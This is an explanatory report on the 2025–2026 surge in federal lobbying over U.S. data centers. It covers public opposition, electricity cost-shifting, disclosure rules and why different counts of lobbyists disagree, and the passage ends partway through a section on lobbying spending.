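# Lobbying on data centers in the United States: the doubling of groups between 2025 and 2026

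## Background: the data center dispute and the rules on reporting lobbying

More than 200 companies, trade associations and advocacy groups reported lobbying the U.S. federal government on data centers between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 in the same quarter of 2025. POLITICO reviewed the quarter's disclosure filings, and its energy and environment service, E&E News, published the count on July 28 (Cama, 2026, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*).

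A data center is a building full of computer servers and their power and cooling equipment. The United States has had data centers for decades, but for most of that time few national politicians said much about them. Pew Research Center (2026) did not ask the public about them until January 2026. By that summer, members of Congress had introduced bills to halt new construction nationwide. The change came from the size of the building boom and from worry about who would pay for it, which is a concern in most of the lobbying.

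### Why data centers became a political issue

Hatfield (2026), in *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*, counted more than 3,000 operating data centers in February 2026 and at least 1,500 more in development. Scott (2026), in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts*, a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government, gives an industry estimate of over 5,400 in operation. The figures differ so much because the industry has no standard for which facilities to count, so both are best treated as rough. Nobody disputes that the number is growing, though. Generative AI needs far more computing than ordinary web services, and developers cannot build fast enough to meet demand. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, an article on the real estate firm's market data, put capacity in the main U.S. markets at 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, with a vacancy rate of 1.4%.

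The new buildings are also much larger than the old ones. According to Scott, an ordinary company data center draws 5 to 10 megawatts. A "hyperscale" center, which serves cloud and AI companies, has at least 5,000 servers and 100,000 square feet of floor, and typically draws about 100 megawatts. Running around the clock, such a center uses 876 million kilowatt-hours a year, about as much as 81,000 homes. Data centers consumed roughly 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and Scott cites estimates of 6.7% to 12% for 2028. This wide range matters politically because utilities must decide now how much to build, and demand may turn out to be half of what developers have told them to expect.

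The other physical complaint is about water use. Many data centers cool their servers by evaporating fresh water, and Scott estimates that a large hyperscale site uses up to 5 million gallons a day, as much as a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. About a fifth of U.S. data centers are in watersheds already under moderate to high stress. Power plants withdraw far more water, about 41% of all that Americans take from rivers, lakes and aquifers, but they return much of it to the source, while the water that data centers evaporate does not return to the local supply.

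Supporters respond by pointing to jobs and tax revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, part of the densest cluster of data centers in the world, the industry brought in an estimated $733 million in tax revenue in fiscal 2023. According to an industry group, data centers account for about 78,000 jobs statewide, including some 17,900 in operating the buildings and 36,700 in constructing them. Critics reply that few of the jobs are permanent, since the studies that Scott reviewed found 12 to 30 temporary construction jobs for each permanent operating job. They also object to tax breaks. Virginia's legislative auditors estimate that the state waived nearly $1 billion in sales tax for data centers, and only 11 of the 36 states with subsidies aimed at the industry disclose which companies receive them.

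Until recently most people did not live near a data center. Hatfield notes that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas and 89% are within five miles of another. Developers have since moved into rural counties, where residents and officials have little experience with projects this large. *Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a dispute over a 190-acre, 250-megawatt campus that Natelli Investments proposed in Wake County, North Carolina. Residents organized protests and petitions over water, air quality and cost. One of them, Lorraine McAvoy, told local media that the bill for new infrastructure does not go to the developer: "It goes to the people, the consumers of the utility." Natelli withdrew its applications, citing changes to the zoning ordinance.

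The best-known running tally of such fights comes from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI firm 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. That is roughly as much as in all of 2025. Rogelberg reports that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the same three months, with at least one group in every state but one.

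The next quarter was calmer. Opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion between April and June, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage, 金融界's *美国数据中心建设遭遇民间抵制，二季度680亿美元项目受阻* (2026), adds that the 45 projects were more than half of the new large projects that Data Center Watch tracked that quarter, and puts the number of opposition groups at 843. The number of groups therefore multiplied in the winter but barely grew in the spring, when POLITICO found so many organizations lobbying in Washington. This timing is consistent with lobbying that followed local unrest with a lag, but also with several other explanations, and two quarters of data are too few to tell which is right.

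The "blocked or delayed" figures require caution because they count canceled campuses together with postponed hearings. The Natelli case shows how hard it can be to tell whether protest, zoning or something else stopped a project. Data Center Watch also names regulatory compliance, the availability of utility service and an aging grid as causes of delay. It sells its project-level data, so readers without a paid copy cannot check how it determined the causes.

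Government decisions and election results also show the backlash, and they do not depend on one firm's judgment. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists local governments that adopted a moratorium, a legal pause on approving or building data centers, before any developer had applied. The town council of Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted one that runs through 2031, citing its water supply. New York became the first state to enact a moratorium on large projects. Hatfield reports that in the November 2026 elections, voters in at least 38 jurisdictions chose to limit or ban data centers.

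National polls moved the same way. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) describes Pew's latest survey of 10,548 adults, conducted from July 20 to August 9, 2026. The survey repeated questions Pew had asked 8,512 adults in January about whether data centers are mostly good or mostly bad for particular things.

| Share of U.S. adults who consider data centers "mostly bad" for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
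|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life of people nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Only 4% of Americans called data centers mostly good for the environment, energy costs or life nearby. *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that six in ten would be uncomfortable with one in their area. The industry does best on jobs and taxes, where about a quarter of the public or less sees harm, but even there that share grew by more than half in seven months.

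Opposition is higher when polls ask about building a data center nearby. Jones (2026), in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, reported that 71% of Americans in a Gallup poll opposed building an AI data center in their local area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. According to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*, this exceeded the 63% peak in opposition to nuclear power plants that Gallup recorded in 2001. Respondents' reasons included water use (18%), energy use (18%) and higher utility bills (15%). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* also reports that opposition rose from 49% to 61% in four months.

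These polls probably overstate how fixed the opposition is. Pew found that many people were unsure about data centers or unfamiliar with them. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reported that many of the more than 2,000 people POLITICO polled were willing to accept a local data center even if it slightly raised their electric bills. Because opinion still shifts with the wording of a question, both sides have reason to try to influence it.

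Data centers face opposition in both parties. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, cite Gallup figures of 75% opposition among Democrats and 63% among Republicans, along with survey data in which conservative Republicans were more opposed than moderate ones. Republican officials more often raise tax breaks and strain on the grid, while Democrats more often raise the environment. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food & Water Watch compared the dispute to the early fight over fracking in New York, which also angered Republicans before it became a partisan issue. For now, lobbyists on either side have possible allies and opponents in both parties.

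### Who sets electricity prices, and how costs shift

Much of the lobbying is about electric bills, and authority over those has been split between the states and the federal government since the Federal Power Act of 1935. State utility commissions approve retail rates, the prices utilities charge homes, shops and factories, and oversee the local wires. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale power, which generators sell to utilities and other resellers, and the long-distance transmission lines that cross state borders. However, city-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives mostly set their own rates, and most of Texas runs on a separate grid where state officials handle nearly all regulation.

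Data centers straddle this line. States regulate them as retail customers, but the largest ones connect directly to the transmission system, which FERC oversees, and their demand can raise wholesale prices for everyone who buys from the same market. This is why interconnection, the process and terms by which a power plant or large customer joins the grid, became a federal matter. In 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright instructed FERC to consider regulating it for data centers. The same division of authority is why a bill in Congress about retail rates tends to direct state regulators to *consider* a policy instead of setting the rate itself.

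Most of these proposals respond to the fear of a cost shift, in which other customers pay costs that one customer caused. Suppose, for example, that a developer asks a utility for 200 megawatts. The utility builds a $60 million substation to serve the site, and the state commission allows it to collect $6 million a year to cover repayment, taxes and its permitted profit. If the data center opens and pays that $6 million through its rates, other customers pay nothing extra.

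If the developer cancels after the utility has finished the work, someone must still pay for the substation. The commission may decide that the utility was careless and leave its shareholders with the loss. If it finds that the utility acted reasonably on what it knew, the $6 million goes into general rates, and the 300,000 remaining customers pay an average of $20 a year each for equipment they didn't request.

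A contract can prevent most of this. If the developer had agreed at the outset to pay $45 million on cancellation, only $15 million of the cost would be left to recover, or $1.5 million a year on the same terms, and the average customer would pay $5 instead of $20. A large-load tariff contains terms of this kind. It is a set of rates and contract conditions that a utility applies only to very large customers. Both sides hire lobbyists in large part because the details are worth a lot of money to them.

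Costs can shift to other customers even if the data center opens. If its rates covered only $3 million of the yearly cost, everyone else would pay $10 more. A data center can also lower other customers' bills. If it paid $9 million a year, it would cover its own substation and leave $3 million toward the poles, wires and plants that all customers share, which could take $10 off the average bill. Utilities and data center companies often make this argument, and the arithmetic is correct. Whether it holds in a given place depends on the contract, how long the customer stays and what else the utility must build.

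State contracts also don't prevent data centers from raising other customers' bills through wholesale power prices. When new demand raises those prices, utilities pay more for the electricity they resell, and state commissions generally must let them pass on costs that arise under FERC-approved rates. Rogelberg cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. Ratepayers, meaning anyone who pays a utility's electricity bill, could therefore pay more because of data centers elsewhere in the region, even if their own state has strict rules for large customers.

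### What the law requires lobbyists to report

POLITICO could count the organizations lobbying on data centers because of the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House collect the filings and explain the rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025). Their guidance does not have the force of law, and they cannot enforce the Act. The U.S. Attorney for the District of Columbia is responsible for enforcement.

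The Act covers only federal lobbying. Its requirements depend on "lobbying contacts", which are spoken, written or electronic communications to covered officials on behalf of a client about matters such as legislation, regulations or federal programs. All members of Congress and their staff are covered officials. The list for the executive branch is much shorter. It includes the president, White House staff, agency heads and certain political appointees, but excludes nearly all career civil servants.

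A person counts as a client's lobbyist if the client pays for the work, the work includes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the person's time for that client over any three-month period. Preparation and research count toward the 20% if the person means to use them in a contact. The lobbyist's employer must then register within 45 days. A lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500 in a quarter for lobbying, and an organization that lobbies through its own staff is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter.

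These tests let some lobbying go unreported. In an example from the guidance, a law firm has one lawyer who contacts officials but spends 15% of her time for the client on lobbying, and another who spends 25% but never contacts anyone. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm need not register, whatever the client pays. Changes to the dollar thresholds cannot explain the doubling between 2025 and 2026. Officials adjust the thresholds for inflation every four years, and the current amounts took effect in January 2025, before either of the quarters that POLITICO compared.

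In lobbying filings, the *client* is the organization on whose behalf someone lobbies, and the *registrant* is the firm or organization that files the report. An organization with its own lobbyists is both. A lobbying firm files a separate report for each client, and an organization with in-house lobbyists files its own, so a utility with in-house lobbyists and three outside firms would appear in four reports each quarter. Counting the organizations that lobby therefore means counting clients, not reports. A trade association counts as one client however many members it has, but it must name any member that gives more than $5,000 in a quarter toward the lobbying and helps direct it, unless its website already lists that member and the member does not largely control the effort.

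Registrants report on a form called the LD-2, due 20 days after each quarter ends. The form for April to June 2026 was due July 20, eight days before E&E News published the count. The entries below come from a completed LD-2, the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which Aaron S. Cutler signed as a partner on April 14, 2026, during the filing period for the first quarter.

| Line of the form | Entry in the report of April 14, 2026 |
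|---|---|
| 15. General issue area code | RES (real estate and land use) |
| 16. What the lobbying was about, in the filer's words | "Land development with respect to AI Data Centers and federal regulation" |
| 17. Houses of Congress and agencies contacted | House of Representatives; Department of Defense; General Services Administration; Department of Homeland Security |
| 18. Lobbyists, with past government posts | Aaron S. Cutler (House committee and leadership staff, 2009–2014); Norm B. Coleman (U.S. Senate, 2003–2009); Daniel Winkler (staff of Kyrsten Sinema in the House and Senate, 2015–2025) |

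The most informative part is line 18, where registrants must disclose any covered post that a lobbyist has held in the previous 20 years. The posts disclosed here include a Senate seat and Cutler's four years as deputy policy director of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which has since handled the main data center bill.

From line 16, a reader learns that the client cares about land for AI data centers, but not which regulation it has in mind or what it wants done about it. The form has no box for whether a client supports or opposes a measure. The guidance calls for a fuller description. Registrants must list the number of any bill involved and also explain the issue well enough for an outsider to understand it without looking up the bill. In practice, filers choose the wording. Line 15 requires a code, but there is none for data centers. Someone who searched only the filings under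 energy or utilities would miss this one, which turns up only in a search of the text.

The registrant also reports a single amount of money on the form. A lobbying firm reports its income from the client, while an organization with its own lobbyists reports its expenses. Registrants don't divide the amount by issue, so a company that lobbied on taxes, trade and data centers reports one total for all three. They report amounts under $5,000 as "less than $5,000" and give good-faith estimates of larger amounts to the nearest $10,000. For example, a firm that earned $5,700 and one that earned $14,000 both report $10,000. Organizations with in-house lobbyists must include what they paid to outside firms, which report the same fees as income, so adding up every form counts some dollars twice.

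Once registered, an organization must file every quarter until it ends its registration, even if it spends less than the threshold. The record therefore includes very small sums. For example, Food & Water Watch, one of the most vocal supporters of a national moratorium, reported under $5,000 for April to June 2026.

Much of what most people would call lobbying is not reported on the LD-2. The Act's definition excludes efforts to influence state and local officials and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact their representatives. In the guidance's example, a company hires one firm to help plan such a campaign and another to place advertisements. The company must report the cost of producing the plan if the plan also serves federal lobbying, but not the fees for the advertising space. The original statute, govinfo's *Public Law 104–65* (1995), likewise exempts speeches, articles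 and anything else that a group distributes to the public or puts out through mass media.

Written comments that a company files in a public proceeding are exempt too, because they are already public. This exemption matters more for data centers than for most subjects because much of the dispute takes place in formal cases at FERC. But when work on the comments also supports a private approach to a covered official, the guidance treats that work as lobbying activity, and a registrant must report its cost.

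Charities, trade associations and companies may report their lobbying spending under the definitions in the tax code instead of those in the Act. The tax definitions, unlike the Act's, include state and grassroots lobbying. An organization that chooses them must use them for the whole calendar year and may not subtract the state and grassroots portion. The dollar totals of two trade associations can therefore cover quite different activities, and the only sign of this on the form is which of three boxes (Method A, B or C) each association checked.

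## How many groups lobbied, and how they were counted

### POLITICO's count

POLITICO counted more than 200 organizations lobbying on data centers in spring 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier. Lobbying reports have no code for data centers, so the count relied on what filers wrote. Comparing the same quarter in both years makes sense because some parts of the congressional calendar are busier than others. But two quarters cannot show whether the number climbed steadily or jumped in spring 2026.

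Electric utilities were among the most active organizations, according to Cama. Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Intel reported lobbying on data center legislation, as did real estate developers and construction unions. Environmental groups such as the Sierra Club also lobbied.

| Subject, April to June 2026 | Number reported | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| All data center issues | More than 200 | Companies, associations and advocacy groups |
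| Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340 and S. 5028) | About three dozen | Companies |
| Executive branch action, such as FERC's proposals and the White House's voluntary pledge on electricity costs | More than 20 | Companies or groups |
| GRID Act (S. 3852), which would make new data centers build their own power supply | More than a dozen | Filings |
| National moratorium (S. 4214 and H.R. 9442) | No figure, only "significant attention" | Filings |

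These rows cannot be added together, because the units differ and one organization can appear in several rows. Even if no organization appeared twice, the three subjects with figures would account for only about 70 of the 200-plus organizations. Well over half must therefore have named the moratorium, some other bill, or data centers in general terms, and no single bill drew most of the groups.

POLITICO did not publish the exact totals, the search terms or the names of the organizations, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The smallest rise that fits the wording is from 99 to 201, or 103%. Rises from 95 to 205 (116%) and from 70 to 240 (243%) fit equally well. A reporter who had found 70 organizations would probably have written that the number tripled, so the true totals are likely to be fairly close to the round numbers, but the published figures support only "more than doubled".

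The missing search terms matter more, because without them a reader cannot tell whether POLITICO counted a utility that wrote about "large loads", or one that named the Ratepayer Protection Act without using the words "data center". Without the organizations' names, a reader also cannot tell which ones were new in 2026, or whether POLITICO counted a parent company and its subsidiary once or twice. The filings are public, so anyone could do a similar count, but someone who made different choices would get a different number.

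### Counts of lobbyists

The longest series on the subject is a count of individual lobbyists by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants stricter regulation of AI. The group searched House lobbying filings from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady 2026) reported that the number of lobbyists who specifically mentioned data centers rose from 68 in 2022 to more than 400 in 2025. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore 2026) gives exact figures of 78 for 2023 and 406 for 2025, so nearly all of the growth came after 2023.

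Tanglis and O'Grady give two growth rates for the same three years, "nearly 500 percent" in their key findings and 449% in a later passage. The first is correct, because the number of people rose about sixfold, from 68 to 406, an increase of 497%. A 449% increase would require either a starting point of 74 or a 2025 total of about 373, which contradicts the "more than 400" in the same sentence as the 449% figure. The press release, Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*, rounds the increase up to 500%.

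This sixfold rise is consistent with POLITICO's doubling because Public Citizen compared 2022 with 2025, while POLITICO compared 2025 with 2026. Public Citizen also counted everyone who lobbied on data centers at least once in a year, which gives a higher number than counting a single quarter. Its counts are evidence that the rise was well under way before 2026.

Growth rates can differ greatly depending on what is counted. Tanglis and O'Grady counted lobbyists, clients and lobbyist-client pairs in the same filings, for AI issues as a whole. The number of lobbyists rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,570 in 2025, an increase of 168%. The number of clients rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000. The number of lobbyist-client pairs, in which a person who lobbies for five clients counts five times, rose from 1,672 to 6,110, or 265%. Pairs grew faster than lobbyists because the average lobbyist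 in the data had about 1.3 AI clients in 2022 and 1.7 in 2025.

These units are easy to confuse. Moore reports the 6,110 pairs as 6,110 lobbyists, a few paragraphs after correctly reporting 3,570 people. Tanglis and O'Grady encourage the mistake by writing that clients "hired" 6,110 lobbyists.

Two other reviews of 2025 filings often come up in discussions of data center lobbying, but neither counted the groups. OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics, looked at the first three quarters of the year. Neugarten's *Data Centers Are Fueling the Lobbying Industry* reported that Meta had 21 more lobbyists in 2025 than in 2024, and that OpenAI went from three in 2023 to 18 in 2024. OpenSecrets' summary for subscribers, *Data centers are fueling the lobbying industry* (2025), repeats the description of OpenAI's increase as "nearly seven-fold", although going from three to 18 is a sixfold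 increase. More importantly, these figures include all of each company's lobbyists, whatever they worked on, so hiring ten people to lobby on copyright would raise a company's total as much as hiring ten to lobby on data centers.

The news organization NOTUS reviewed the filings for October to December 2025. In *Utility and AI interests are spending millions lobbying Congress...*, Larreal, Dayak and Lozada wrote of "dozens" of companies but gave no total. "Dozens" could mean fewer than 100 or somewhat more, so it cannot fill the gap between POLITICO's two quarters. The review is more useful for the wording it quotes. Exelon, a utility, listed "data center load growth matters", Oracle listed power generation for AI data centers, and the water-treatment company Ecolab listed the water and energy efficiency of data centers. Several of the companies sell equipment or services to data center owners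 or their power suppliers, rather than owning data centers or supplying power themselves.

Nobody appears to have repeated POLITICO's count for July to September 2026, so it is unknown whether the number of groups lobbying on data centers kept growing after June. The closest figures for that quarter are in two news reports on related lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that spending by three AI companies rose by 22% from the previous quarter. Geman (2026), in *Permitting deal draws lobbying blitz as hurdles mount*, found a new Senate bill on permits for energy projects listed throughout the third-quarter filings, including that of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's main trade association. Geman named about 20 of the interested parties as examples, from oil companies and mining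 interests to environmental groups, and did not count the rest.

### One bill counted four ways

Counts of lobbyists on the Ratepayer Protection Act show how much the method matters. Two newsrooms used the same quarter's filings and got quite different results. The bill would direct states to consider new rules on who pays for the grid upgrades that data centers need. POLITICO found about three dozen companies that lobbied on it. Techstrong, a technology publisher, searched for both the bill's number and its title and then removed false matches. *Who really pays for America's data-center boom?* (Shimel, 2026) reports the results.

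| What was counted for the Ratepayer Protection Act | Total, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies (POLITICO) | About 36 |
| Organizations (Techstrong) | 50 |
| Filings (Techstrong) | 53 |
| Named lobbyists (Techstrong) | 206 |

There are three more filings than organizations, so very few organizations had more than one report that named the bill. The number of lobbyists is much higher because the average organization listed about four. For example, a report in the U.S. Senate database that Kenneth Lynch signed on July 20, 2026, covers one organization with three lobbyists and names the bill three times, once under each lobbyist. Depending on the counting method, that report adds one filing, one organization, three lobbyists or three mentions.

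The numbers of organizations, filings and lobbyists can also change at different rates. Suppose each of the 50 organizations hired one outside firm in the next quarter, and each firm assigned two lobbyists new to the bill. Filings would rise from 53 to 103 (94%) and lobbyists from 206 to 306 (49%), but the number of organizations would stay the same. Counting organizations, as POLITICO did, is the best way to measure how widely interest has spread, but a poor way to measure how hard anyone is lobbying.

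The gap between 36 and 50 is harder to explain, since both numbers are supposed to count roughly the same thing. POLITICO may have left out some trade associations, although Cama included the Edison Electric Institute, which is one. It may have searched only for the title and missed reports that gave only the number. Late filings probably explain little, because Shimel was writing in the same week as Cama. Shimel's breakdown by industry does not settle it either:

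- 22 were utilities, grid operators or electricity associations
- 14 were industrial or manufacturing interests
- 8 were data center companies or technology trade groups
- 6 were in energy supply, equipment, labor or other fields

These categories combine companies with associations, so a reader cannot remove the associations and see whether about 36 companies remain.

POLITICO's count is more than a quarter below Techstrong's for a bill with a unique number and a fixed title. "Data center issues" has neither, so counts of groups lobbying on the whole subject presumably differ more. A second careful count could plausibly come out at 150 or 280.

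### What a word search misses and what it adds

Most of the uncertainty in the count comes from the words organizations use to describe their lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady warn that any search for specific phrases will undercount, and give the example of "energy infrastructure". Public Citizen left that phrase out because it covers so much else, though some of the organizations that used it were probably lobbying on data centers.

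A lobbying report that Sam Hodas signed on July 20, 2026, now in the U.S. Senate database, shows how a search for "data center" can miss relevant filings. The report covers four lobbyists and contacts with Congress, FERC, the Department of Energy and the White House. Its entry on utilities mentions "energy infrastructure", AI, load growth and the Ratepayer Protection Act, the most advanced data center bill in Congress. A search for the bill's name would find the report, but the phrase "data center" doesn't appear in it.

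Searches can also miss filings because of spelling. Congress.wiki's *2025 third_quarter Filing* (2025) uses "AI/datacenters", which a search for "data center" with a space would miss. Large organizations also describe their work in different levels of detail. Geman notes that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers reported lobbying on permitting legislation without naming the bill that other groups named.

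Figures for AI lobbying cannot substitute for figures on data center lobbying. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* includes its full list of keywords, which POLITICO did not provide. The list includes "robotics", "big data" and "smart glasses" but not "data center", so a utility that lobbied on data centers and never mentioned AI would be missing from the totals. The same article describes a company that gets advice on AI messaging from a firm that is not registered to lobby for it. Nobody has to report that kind of work, so it would not appear in any search.

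Passing mentions, by contrast, can inflate the count. In another second-quarter report in the U.S. Senate database, signed by Robert B. Hamill, "Data center issues generally" is one of 50 lines in the entry on energy, which is one of eight issue areas in the report. POLITICO's count would give this organization the same weight as one that lobbied only on data centers. The organization may well care about the subject, since it also listed the Ratepayer Protection Act and the GRID Act, but the form does not show how much time its lobbyists spent on data centers.

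A plain word search would also count mentions of data centers that concern something other than the American dispute. Larreal and colleagues found a single reference to data centers in Google's report for the last quarter of 2025, and it was to "foreign data centers".

Some of the wording in the reports is copied, so a mention of data centers is weaker evidence of new activity. The report that Hodas signed covers April to June but includes a statement that no specific legislation was pending in "2026 Q1", which looks like text left over from the previous report. Hamill's and Lynch's reports cover different organizations but list several identical entries in the same order, including "Artificial intelligence issues generally" and "Data center issues generally". The Edison Electric Institute used the second phrase in 2025, according to Larreal and colleagues. If organizations share a template,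 adding one line to it could add several of them to the count.

A search that missed a third of the groups in both 2025 and 2026 would still get the growth rate right, but it would overstate growth if filers became more likely to name data centers. As an invented example, suppose that 180 organizations lobbied on data centers in 2025 and half of them named data centers in their filings, so a search found 90. Suppose that 280 lobbied on them in 2026 and three quarters named them, so a search found 210. The search would show growth of 133% when the real growth was 56%. Filers probably did become more likely to name data centers as the topic became more widely discussed, so some of the measured increase probably reflects this change, though how much is unclear.

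### Why the number rose

The simplest explanation is that the federal government gave people more to lobby about. The Ratepayer Protection Act did not exist in the spring of 2025. According to LegiList's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks legislation, Representative Gabe Evans introduced the House bill on June 18, 2026, only 12 days before the end of the quarter that POLITICO counted, but fifty organizations named it in their reports. Some of their work probably came before June 18, since lobbyists often see drafts, and a report written in July can include a bill number that had not been assigned in May. FERC's consideration of rules for connecting data centers to the grid was also new, because the Energy Secretary did not ask for it until later in 2025.

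Research on earlier issues supports this explanation. Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues (2009) found in *Congressional and Presidential Effects on the Demand for Lobbying* that the number of lobbyists in an issue area depends on government activity as well as on social movements and economic trends. Congressional interest, which they measured by the number of hearings, had a larger effect than government spending. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues argue in *Drawing Lobbyists to Washington* that interest groups may suggest a new policy, but that officials usually have to act on it before more than a few groups start lobbying. On this account, groups lobby largely because Congress or an agency is already doing something that could help or hurt them.

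Bills alone cannot explain the growth in lobbying, though. Public Citizen had already counted 406 data center lobbyists in 2025, before the Ratepayer Protection Act existed. Other federal actions that year included a declaration of a national energy emergency and, as Neugarten notes, executive orders to speed up data center construction, so an increase in federal action overall fits the timing better than an increase in bills. Lobbyists describe a similar change for AI in general. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the firm Monument Advocacy, who said that companies had been lobbying on AI "in the abstract" a year earlier but now had real government actions to respond to.

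More companies also have money at stake. According to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026), the five largest cloud companies plan more than $750 billion in capital spending in 2026, up 67% from 2025. That spending creates business for builders, landowners, and makers of turbines and cooling systems, all of whom gain or lose from federal rules. New trade groups have also appeared, including the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which was announced in November 2025 and counts Meta, Microsoft and ExxonMobil among its members. It had not yet shown up in lobbying filings when Tanglis and O'Grady wrote about it.

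The best figure for newcomers covers AI lobbying in general and relates only loosely to data centers. Oprysko reports a Bloomberg Government finding that more than 100 organizations hired lobbyists on AI for the first time in the first quarter of 2026. Many wanted to sell AI tools to federal agencies or keep track of new rules, and one was a drone manufacturer. Some evidence suggests that the growth in data center lobbying is not just part of a general rise in AI lobbying. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times count of more than 500 organizations that lobbied on AI in the first half of 2025, about the same as in the first half of 2024. But that count ends where POLITICO's comparison begins, so it doesn't rule out a general surge later.

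At least among utilities, the increase seems to come more from existing lobbying clients taking up a new subject than from new companies. Elizabeth Whitney, a lobbyist for electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, told Cama, "At this point, almost all my clients are lobbying on this." Utilities like these had been buying and selling power for decades before the AI boom. Utilities and their associations were the largest group in Techstrong's list.

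Public pressure is another possible explanation. Patrick Drupp of the Sierra Club told Cama that members of Congress were reacting to constituents' anger about electricity prices. That is plausible given the polling and local protests, and environmental groups did join the lobbying. However, public anger mostly reaches lobbyists through officials. Voters complain, a member of Congress writes a bill, and a utility sends someone to discuss it. If that happened here, public pressure and federal action are steps in the same process, not competing explanations. Pressure could also have worked more directly, if companies sought federal help against local opponents before any bill appeared. Alex Vogel, whose firm represents the chip maker Nvidia, told Oprysko that most of the action was still at the state and local level and predicted "a renewed push" on the federal side.

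Some of the lobbying may be existing work reported under a new name. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that there is no such thing as an AI client, because "every client has AI embedded now." A utility that lobbied on "load growth" in 2025 could hold the same meetings in 2026 and list the subject as data centers. The reporting rules make this more likely, since filers must list the bills they lobby on. Once Congress puts a long-running dispute over electricity rates into a data center bill, groups already lobbying on that dispute have to name the bill.

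Public Citizen's figures for AI fit the idea that existing lobbyists account for much of the growth. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of lobbyists who reported work on AI issues rose by 2,238, while the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. The number who did not report any AI work therefore fell by about 1,200. Some of those people left the profession and newcomers replaced them, but many probably added AI to their existing work. A tax lobbyist who starts meeting with officials about data centers is doing new work, not just relabeling old work, even though this does not add to the number of lobbyists.

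The evidence favors federal action as the main cause of the rise between the two quarters, with public pressure behind part of that action. Federal action fits the timing best, prior research supports it, and it explains why so many long-established utilities were involved. Relabeling almost certainly contributed to the rise. The evidence that new companies contributed is weaker than the size of the building boom would suggest, mainly because nobody has published a list that would identify them.

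Better data could do much to settle this, because the four explanations predict different results, and most of the data is already public. A researcher could run one published set of search terms on the reports from every quarter since 2023 and match the clients by name. This would sort the organizations that named data centers in the spring of 2026 into those that had also named them a year earlier, those that had filed only on other subjects, and those that had not filed at all. For the second group, the researcher would then compare the old and new reports line by line.

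| Explanation | What the matched filings should show |
|---|---|
| More federal action | Existing clients add data centers in the quarter when a bill or FERC proposal appears, and name it |
| More companies with a stake | A large share of the clients had never filed before, and many are suppliers or developers |
| Public pressure | Clients with projects in places with organized opposition add the subject sooner than similar clients elsewhere |
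| Relabeling | The clients, lobbyists, agencies and amounts stay about the same, while "data center" replaces terms such as "load growth" |

Public pressure would be the hardest to isolate. The filings do not show where a client's projects are, so a researcher would have to get the locations and dates of local disputes from other sources. Even then, a utility that began lobbying after both a protest in its territory and a new bill in Congress could have been responding to either one.

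## How much money was spent

Nobody can say how much organizations have spent lobbying the federal government on data centers, because lobbying reports do not divide spending by issue. Most published figures add up all the lobbying spending of every organization that mentioned data centers, so they are far too high. The amounts that clearly went to data center policy are much smaller, and most come from one trade association.

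### What $42.4 million paid for

Shimel found that the 50 organizations that named the Ratepayer Protection Act in their reports for April to June 2026 spent about $42.4 million on federal lobbying that quarter. Shimel warns that this is not what they spent on the bill, and that the figure may include some money twice.

The figure could be far off because the House sponsor introduced the bill only 12 days before the quarter ended. If the organizations spent evenly through the quarter and worked only on the bill after it was introduced, they would have spent about $5.6 million on it. They obviously worked on other issues too, so the true amount is probably much lower, although work on early drafts would add something.

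Large companies with many interests account for much of the total. Cama lists Meta and Google among the companies that lobbied on the bill. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by a political reform group, reports second-quarter spending of nearly $6 million by Meta and $5.3 million by Google's parent company, Alphabet. If Techstrong's total includes both amounts in full, they make up about a quarter of it. But some of this lobbying was unrelated to electric bills. Issue One's main complaint about Meta in this period is that it tried to insert legal immunity into a child safety bill.

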